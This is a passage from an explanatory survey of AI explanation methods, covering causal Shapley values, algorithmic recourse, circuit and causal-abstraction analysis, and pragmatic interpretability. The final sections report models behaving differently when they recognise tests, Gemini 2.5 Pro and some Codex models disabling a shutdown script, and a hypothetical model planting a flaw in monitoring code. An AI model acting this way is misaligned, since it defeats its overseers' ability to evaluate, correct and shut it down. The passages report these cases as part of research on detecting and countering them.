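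One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race came before eight other features, such as education and marital status, in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Somebody checking for discrimination could easily miss this by looking only at direct effects.

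One can also restrict the orders while using the causal value function. Heskes and colleagues compare the options with an example in which season affects temperature and temperature affects bike rentals. To put numbers on it, suppose that a model reads only temperature and predicts 100 more rentals per degree. The yearly average is 10 °C, winter days average 4 °C and autumn days 14 °C. On two days at 13 °C, one in each season, the model predicts 300 rentals more than average. The scores are:

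| | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal | −300 | +600 | +200 | +100 |
| Asymmetric causal | −600 | +900 | +400 | −100 |

The marginal scores are the same on both days. The asymmetric scores match how people might describe the weather, with the winter day 9 degrees warmer than usual for the season and the autumn day 1 degree cooler.

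Asymmetric scores have the drawback that a causal link of zero strength can change them. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼. Heskes and colleagues show that adding a causal link of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for X₁ and ½ for X₂.

### Advice to a rejected applicant

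*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, whose bank has rejected his loan application. He might ask which factors led to the rejection, or how he can improve his chances. Scores for the model's inputs address the first question. Answering the second, a problem researchers call algorithmic recourse, also requires knowing how Mario's actions would change his circumstances.

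Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with numbers. A bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If we change one input at a time, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to her savings, and

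85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

so a salary of $85,000 is enough. The model's formula gives one point per dollar of salary, while in her life a dollar of salary is worth 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points. Advice based on the formula alone would have asked for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

Ignoring causal links can also produce advice that fails. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. Raising her income by 0.5 would be enough if her spending stayed the same. But if each extra unit of income raises her spending by α, she needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α), which is 2.5 when α = 0.8. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

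Plečko and colleagues add that a person's circumstances change between two applications. A student who fails an exam and attends office hours before the resit has the same ability but may have slept better or worse. So even a perfect account of how the student would have done on the first exam after attending office hours doesn't determine how they will do on the resit.

An action can also get an applicant a better prediction without making her a better borrower. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If many applicants do this, the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice stops working. Useful advice must therefore take into account the model's rule, the action's effects on the applicant's other features, and its effect on her ability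 to repay. Attribution scores carry information only about the model's rule.

### Causal Integrated Gradients

Causal Shapley values take a lot of computation, and Heskes and colleagues demonstrated them on data with only seven features. The gradient method takes less computation, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to inputs with a known causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

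For each feature with causes in the graph, they fit a small model s that predicts it from those causes. The remainder r is whatever the causes don't explain. As the path runs from baseline to input, each feature's change then has an inherited part and a part of its own, and the method credits the inherited part to the causes. If the explained model f reads only x₂, and x₁ causes x₂, the scores are

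- x₁: ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x₂)(∂s/∂x₁)(dx₁/dα) dα
- x₂: ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x₂)(dr/dα) dα

The scores still add up to the output minus the baseline output. In our example, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, so r is always 0 and the scores are (1, 0), as with asymmetric Shapley values. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on root causes and may underrate the steps in between.

The first of their three tests used simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and a linear model. Because they had written the simulation, they could calculate how setting a feature to its actual value instead of its baseline value changes the model's output. For features with no causes of their own, the rank correlation between these effects and the new scores was nearly perfect. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours instead of minutes, and ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. This was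 a favourable test, since the method received the simulation's true mechanisms and didn't have to learn them.

In the second test, a neural network used the gene activity of simulated cells to predict how far the cells had developed. The known drivers in the simulation were transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. The new method ranked these drivers higher than any competing method did.

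The third test used real blood cells, some of them treated with the signalling protein interferon-β. A network learned to recognise the treated cells from the activity of 6,941 genes. The true graph for these genes is unknown, so the researchers used one from OmniPath, a curated database. Their method's score for ranking interferon-responsive transcription factors above other genes was two to three times that of Deep SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The list of responsive factors came from another algorithm and is only approximate, but a biologist looking for regulators would probably still prefer the new method. Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients were better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells, so they would probably be more useful for finding markers of treatment.

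Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging a model, because it can give a high score to a feature the model never uses.

### FADO and five small causal structures

Causal Shapley values and Causal Integrated Gradients explain a model's output. A scientist may care more about the outcome that the model predicts, and the difference matters when one of the model's inputs is an effect of that outcome, such as a symptom of the disease being predicted. As *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains, a variant called do-Shapley addresses this by replacing the model's output in the value function with the outcome itself.

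Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate effects on the outcome without needing a graph. They standardise each feature and define its effect as

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y)

They then generate many artificial tables from random causal models. Because they can compute every τ for these models, they can train a neural network to predict the effects from the table alone. Given a new table, the network estimates all the effects in one pass.

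To compare FADO with SHAP, they built five small causal structures and drew 50 random versions of each. The average results were:

| Structure | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| X₁ → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

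SHAP gives the same score, 0.52, to a cause of the outcome and to an effect of it, and it gives almost nothing to a cause that works through another feature. SHAP measures what helps a model predict, so this isn't an error, but its scores can be a very poor guide to action. FADO correctly gives zero to every feature that has no effect. It underestimates the nonzero effects, by half in the first row, and Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking features, not for estimating effect sizes.

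On 500 new simulated causal models with five features, linear relations and non-Gaussian noise, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. The comparison favours FADO because these models came from the same families as its training data. In a separate test on linear models, do-Shapley reached a correlation of 0.95 and causal Shapley values only 0.59, although both used the true causal model. Evidently, explaining a prediction is a poor substitute for explaining the outcome, even when the causal graph is correct.

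FADO showed a weakness on real data. In a marketing experiment that sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers, the researchers added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. Changing this column can't affect the outcome, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03 and the e-mail's effect at −0.01. FADO had handled this structure, Y → X₁, perfectly in simulation. Across 124 real randomised trials without such added columns, its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results.

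### When nobody knows the graph

Researchers seldom know the causal graph, which is the obvious objection to using it. Frye and colleagues grant that a full causal model is "exceedingly rare" in machine learning, where a dataset may have thousands of features. Plečko and colleagues think that methods requiring one are too demanding for most applications.

People often know some of the causal relations among the inputs without running an experiment. For example, they know that education doesn't change a person's age. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) accepts a rough causal ordering of groups of features for both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. For causal Shapley values, the user also states which groups have hidden common causes.

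Another option is to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which constructs a graph from the pattern of dependences among features. But when Flaxman and colleagues used PC to estimate effects in linear models with non-Gaussian noise, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.47 with the true effects for five features and 0.16 for thirteen. Some graphs are impossible for any algorithm to recover from observations. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, for example, the data look the same whichever one causes the other. FADO doesn't commit to one graph, but in such cases it can only average over the possible graphs. Its correlation with the true effects fell to 0.79 for linear models with Gaussian noise, where the data don't determine the direction of the arrows.

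A causal graph can be useful even if it isn't perfect. Michiels and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into theirs and found that extra arrows did almost no harm, while missing or reversed arrows made the scores worse. A hidden common cause is harder to deal with, because the method counts its influence as a direct effect of the feature.

The requirements are stricter for advice to individuals. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and a method that uses only the causal graph to find advice with a high probability of success. A lender without the full model should therefore tell applicants how likely its advice is to work, rather than promise that it will.

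Explanations that leave out the causal graph still need assumptions. An auditor who only wants to know which columns a model uses can rely on marginal scores and ignore how the features are related. But a lender who turns those scores into advice is assuming that no feature affects any other, which is almost certainly false for salary and savings. If the direction of a link is in doubt, the lender can repeat the calculation under each plausible graph and give only the advice that works under all of them.

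## The case for a causal model of the internal computation

Salary affects savings in an applicant's life, but there are also causal relations inside the lender's model, where each layer's activations determine the next layer's. Some researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, look for explanations in these internal relations. They think that explaining a learned function means finding the steps by which a network computes it and checking those steps by intervention. Barez and colleagues see a forerunner of the field in work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite state automata, small machines that follow explicit rules.

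### Explanation and manipulation

The philosophical case draws on James Woodward, whose minimal standard for explanations Watson borrowed. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that explanatory information is information that could be relevant to manipulating the thing explained. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. We can calculate the height from the shadow just as accurately, but lengthening the shadow wouldn't make the pole taller, so the shadow doesn't explain the height. The manipulation needn't be practical. We can say what would happen to the tides if the moon were closer, although we can't move it. Woodward also holds that a relation explains more if it holds under a wider range of interventions.

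This account doesn't by itself require anyone to look inside a model. A person who will change only the inputs of networks A and B needs just the formula y = (a + b) × c.

The argument for studying a model's internal computation comes from the philosophy of the life sciences. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they fit together. Craver's best-known example is the nerve impulse. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the shape of the impulse very accurately. Craver argued that the equations didn't explain how the membrane comes to let ions through, and that biologists could explain this only after they discovered ion channels. In his test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism,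 changing the part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change the part. Neuroscientists check the first when they stimulate or damage brain tissue, and the second when they record from it during a task. Interpretability researchers can check both for any activation in a network.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this view to neural networks. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A program that adds a and b and multiplies the sum by c is behaviourally faithful to both of our networks, but explanatorily faithful only to A. The paper also requires an explanation to be falsifiable, which rules out plausible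 stories that no experiment on the network could contradict.

Their case rests on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. They argue that the field's project is intractable if the conjecture is false. They acknowledge that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A true account of ten thousand small heuristics would meet their standard of faithfulness but teach a reader very little, so the value of explaining a model's internal computation depends on what that computation is like.

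### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component to see what the network does without it. The researcher has to replace the component's output with some value, and choosing that value is like choosing a baseline for attribution. Replacing it with zero can disrupt much more than the information under study, because later layers may rely on the component's usual output. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they have in common.

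Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. In network A, setting either s or c to 0 makes the output 0, although s and c carry different information. Activation patching is more informative. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies a component's value from one run into the other. Because the network itself produced the copied value, the change in the output gives a clue to what the component carries. Path patching is a finer version that sends the copied value only to chosen later components, while the others receive the original.

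Researchers use these tools to search for circuits. If we draw a network as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that carries out a particular task.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Their task was indirect object identification, the name test that He and colleagues later gave to Pythia. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

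A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

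They traced the computation backwards from the output, in three stages:

1. They patched the direct path from each head to the output, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these, the "name movers", gave most of their attention to the right name and copied it to the output. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending to a name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
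2. They looked for the heads that determine where the name movers attend, and found four that direct attention away from the repeated name.
3. They looked for the sources of those four heads' information, and found earlier heads that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group makes the right answer less likely, which the researchers speculate may protect the model from being confidently wrong.

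The message that the earlier heads pass along could be the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the second name in the sentence). To find out which, the experiment used sentences that separate the two. Changing only the position in the earlier heads' output did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads that read that output, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore mostly pass along a position, which the name movers use as a pointer.

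To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's mean output. The average logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. That is impressive for 26 of 144 heads, but the researchers left the rest of the network in place, including the components between the attention layers. The model can't do the task without most of those components.

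When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still omit parts that the model would use if something else failed. To check for this, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The circuit and the model agreed when the heads were chosen at random or removed a whole group at a time. But an algorithm that searched for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads did no worse than the full circuit on faithfulness, with a gap of only 0.1, but failed even the easier removal tests. A high faithfulness score alone is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

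Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by ruling out repeated names, then repeating the right name should make the model answer wrongly. When they repeated the right name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. The share was 0.4% when they added an extra mention of John instead. They acknowledge that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

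Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly so that its findings could be compared with the known circuit. The paper reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because it counts any word other than the right name as an error.

### Causal abstraction

To find a circuit, researchers first locate where a computation happens and then work out what each part does. The theory of causal abstraction supports the opposite order, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Researchers first propose a simple algorithm and then search the network for its variables.

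They need a simple causal model H, the network N and an alignment map τ, which says which part of the network stands for each variable of H and how to translate the part's values. As Geiger and colleagues define it, H is a causal abstraction of N if intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

τ(N with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x)

This must hold for every input x and every intervention that has a counterpart in H. Translation can discard detail, and sometimes it should, because a good simple model merges values that make no difference to the behaviour. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird that pecks at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

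An arbitrary activation might correspond to nothing in H, so researchers normally use values that the network produces on real inputs. In an interchange intervention they take a base input b and a source input s′, and run the network on b while one part X takes the value it has on s′:

N with X set to X(s′), run on b

They do the same to the matching variable of H and compare the outputs.

Take the toy function, with the hypothesis that a network first computes s = a + b and then y = s × c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with output 9, and the source input is (4, 1, 5), with output 25. On the source input s is 5, while c keeps its base value of 3, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 5 × 3 = 15. The possible replacements are:

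| Network | Part replaced | Base value | Source value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| B | p | 3 | 20 | 26 |
| B | q | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| B | p and q | 3 and 6 | 20 and 5 | 25 |

Network A gives the predicted 15. Network B has no unit for s, and none of its replacements gives 15. One experiment therefore separates two networks that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish. Geiger and colleagues represent LIME in their framework as a causal model with just two variables, the input and the output, so it doesn't describe whether a network computes s.

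A single success could be a coincidence, so researchers use many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the two models agree:

IIA = (1/n) × Σⱼ 1[τ(N with X set to X(sⱼ), run on bⱼ) = H with τ(X) set to its value on sⱼ, run on τ(bⱼ)]

Here bⱼ and sⱼ are the base and source of pair j, τ(X) is the variable of H that X stands for, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. The number of pairs is the square of the number of inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that compares four shapes, each of three possible kinds, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs for each inner variable. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the pairs.

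Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and imperfect IIA. Such a network has learned a good solution that differs from the proposed one, which matters if the proposed steps were chosen for fairness or safety. The lab also trains networks to have a desired structure, by performing interchange interventions during training and penalising the network when its output differs from the simple model's. This gives engineers some control over the mechanism, but it can't explain an already trained model.

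### Distributed alignment search

Testing one activation at a time can miss a variable that the network spreads over many. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that decides whether two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its activations are

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
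- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The answer is right for all four inputs.

Suppose our hypothesis is that h₁ stands for x₁. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing x₁ should change the answer to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so their sum is only 1.54 and the answer remains "false". The results for the other 15 input pairs match the hypothesis, which gives an IIA of 94%.

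The variable is encoded in a combination of the two hidden units, and the weighted sum 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals x₁. If we replace that sum and leave the component in the perpendicular direction unchanged, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the answer is "true". With this intervention, the IIA rises to 100%.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system. The procedure is:

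1. Propose a simple model H with an inner variable V. Choose a layer of the network and a number k of dimensions that might hold V.
2. Start with k arbitrary perpendicular directions of length 1, written as the rows of a matrix Q.
3. Draw a base and a source input, run the network on both, and record the layer's activations, h_base and h_source.
4. Replace only the part of the base activations that lies along the k directions: h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base).
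5. Run the rest of the network from h_new, and compare its output with what H gives when V takes its source value.
6. Adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's parameters and H stay fixed.
7. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the IIA.

Researchers have to guess k, so they usually try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns how many dimensions to use for each variable.

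A search this flexible needs many pairs of base and source inputs, because a direction can pass the test on one pair by coincidence. Network B never computes a + b, but it passes our earlier test if we replace the weighted sum 0.33p + 0.94q, because the output is then exactly 15. With the same base and the source (1, 1, 1), the hypothesis predicts 2 × 3 = 6, but the same replacement in B gives about 2.1. No single direction in B passes both tests.

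Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. A person would probably compare each pair and then compare the answers. The network solved the task perfectly, and the researchers tested three ideas about what its first layer represents. Guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5. The best results were:

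| Proposed inner variables | Learned directions | Best groups of neurons found by brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The natural hypothesis looks wrong when tested on individual neurons but perfect when tested in the right coordinates. The researchers also checked whether the directions for "the first pair is equal" instead stored the identity of the first object, and found that they did not (IIA of at most 0.51). Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents equality as such, although the scores come from the same data the researchers used to fit the directions.

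The same check changed their conclusion about a language model, BERT. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "a man in a taxi" implies "a man in a car". A causal model with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words reached an IIA of 1.00. But the directions for the relation split almost perfectly (a score of 0.98) into parts that identify the individual words. BERT was apparently storing the two words at that point and not yet their relation. A causal model can therefore reach an IIA of 1.00 even when one of its variables has a misleading label, and other causal models may score equally well.

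Geiger and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random parameters. The search could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as evidence that the method can't construct a behaviour from nothing. The result is reassuring for small networks, but it suggests that in very large ones some of a high score may come from the search.

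### A causal model of the name task

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies distributed alignment search to the name task in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. The paper's causal model has three inputs, the names in order of appearance, and one inner variable V. V is the position, first or second, of the name that isn't repeated, and the output is the name in that position.

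For example, suppose the base sentence says that John and Mary are at school and John gives a book to someone, so V is "second" and the answer is Mary. In the source sentence, Tom and Anna are at school and Anna gives a book to someone, so V is "first" and the answer is Tom. If we put the source's V into the base run, the causal model predicts "John". This prediction is revealing because John is the wrong answer to the base sentence and doesn't appear in the source. If the patched activations carried a name instead of a position, we would expect "Tom".

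The researchers located V in a 256-dimensional subspace in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name. This fits what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, where attention heads at the same place in the sentence pass on a position. Huang and colleagues then used V to predict when the model would make mistakes, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

A circuit and a causal model describe this behaviour at different levels. The circuit specifies 26 components and how they connect, which helps predict what will happen if a particular head fails. The causal model has one inner variable and is much easier to use for predicting answers, but it leaves out how the network computes V and which heads read it.

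Huang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Their search looks only for linear subspaces, and a network might represent a variable in some other way. More seriously, somebody first has to propose the causal model. This is easy for a task with three names. For a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the most they could propose was a model of how the network handles the multiple-choice format.

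### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require a hypothesis in advance. The method uses attribution to suggest a mechanism and intervention to test it. It involves building an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output word.

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information at each position in the text separately. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs using a small number of active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they use 30 million features. They then substitute the features for the MLPs to get a "replacement model".

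In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt they want to explain, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze each head's attention pattern, meaning how much it attends to each position. The adjusted model then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

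Freezing also makes the arithmetic simple. If aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and w is the total weight of the paths from s to a later feature t, then the edge between them is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

and, apart from constant terms, the edges into t add up to its total input. This resembles the completeness axiom, applied to every step of the computation instead of only to the output. A short prompt can still produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

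The adjusted model can match the original on one prompt and still work differently, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests such hypotheses by changing features in the original model and observing the effects.

Their first example is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed two routes from Dallas to "Austin", one through Texas and one direct. The word "capital" separately activated features for saying the name of a capital. If the graph is right, suppressing different groups of features should have different effects, and it did. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model answer with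 something that wasn't a capital. The researchers had chosen the groups and their labels before running the experiments, which makes the agreement more convincing.

In a second case, the researchers asked the model to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing these features changed the final word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found planned words of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

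Ameisen and colleagues hold activations fixed up to the layer where they intervene, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically and aren't evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Their results are good evidence that the model sometimes reasons in steps or plans ahead, but they don't show how often it does.

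Other researchers can now build the graphs. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public parameters. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library computes a graph, displays it, and lets the user test it by setting features to chosen values. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

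The original graphs froze the attention patterns, which left a large gap. They traced what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the source word. For the name task, this would leave out the central step, in which earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) began to fill the gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding those interactions to the graphs.

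## The case for control without a full explanation

Attribution graphs explain only a minority of prompts well, and the circuit for the name task covers one narrow behaviour of a small model. Because of partial results like these, some researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations. They judge a method by whether it solves a practical problem, and think a partial explanation, or none, is often enough.

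Supporters of control without a full explanation like to cite a problem that Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% in the company's pre-release tests for misaligned behaviour. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them, so the tests no longer showed how it would behave elsewhere.

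Anthropic's interpretability researchers dealt with this by using a steering vector, a direction that one adds to a network's activations, or subtracts from them, while the network runs. They took a pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and recorded the activations h_test and h_real. The vector is the difference:

v = h_test − h_real

During the tests, the researchers replaced the activations h with h − αv, where α sets how much of v is subtracted. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had no circuit or causal model of how Sonnet recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on extensively, did no better than this subtraction.

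### What Google DeepMind gave up

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, uses the Sonnet case to explain why the company's mechanistic interpretability team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar ambition as building a highly precise MRI for AI models.

The team now considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. Networks can also compensate for ablated components, as when other heads in GPT-2 took over from the name movers, so ablation results are hard to interpret. Current models work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, while most methods explain a single step. The team guesses that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main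 factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. It thinks past successes came from the legible part, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained.

The paper argues that an additional researcher would probably do more for its main goal, the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by working on practical problems than on reverse engineering. It calls reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't argue that everyone should abandon it.

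In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, and picks its goals accordingly. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. Investigators need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused. They can collect evidence about this one act without proving that the model would never scheme, which is much harder.

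### Proxy tasks

The team ultimately cares about future models, which nobody can study yet. It therefore picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. In the Sonnet case, the North Star is to stop models from acting differently in tests, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince you of progress towards the North Star.

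The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more once it tried using autoencoders for a practical task. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would hold up better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a given person. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, steering vectors and linear probes worked better. A linear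 probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model, word by word, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and reconsider an earlier step. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result is good evidence for the guess, but it doesn't explain how either model carries out a single step.

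In another project, researchers wanted to control what a model learned. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the subspace for the unwanted concept from the activations during training.

The team warns that people can optimise a proxy until it stops tracking the goal. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

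### The simplest method first

For any proxy task, the team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail. The team applied this rule to a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

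The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. After they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, though they had never looked at its activations.

This diagnosis of Gemini's behaviour in that setting is convincing, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The same behaviour can evidently have different causes in different models, so a fix that works on one has to be tested on others.

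### Judging research by the decisions it enables

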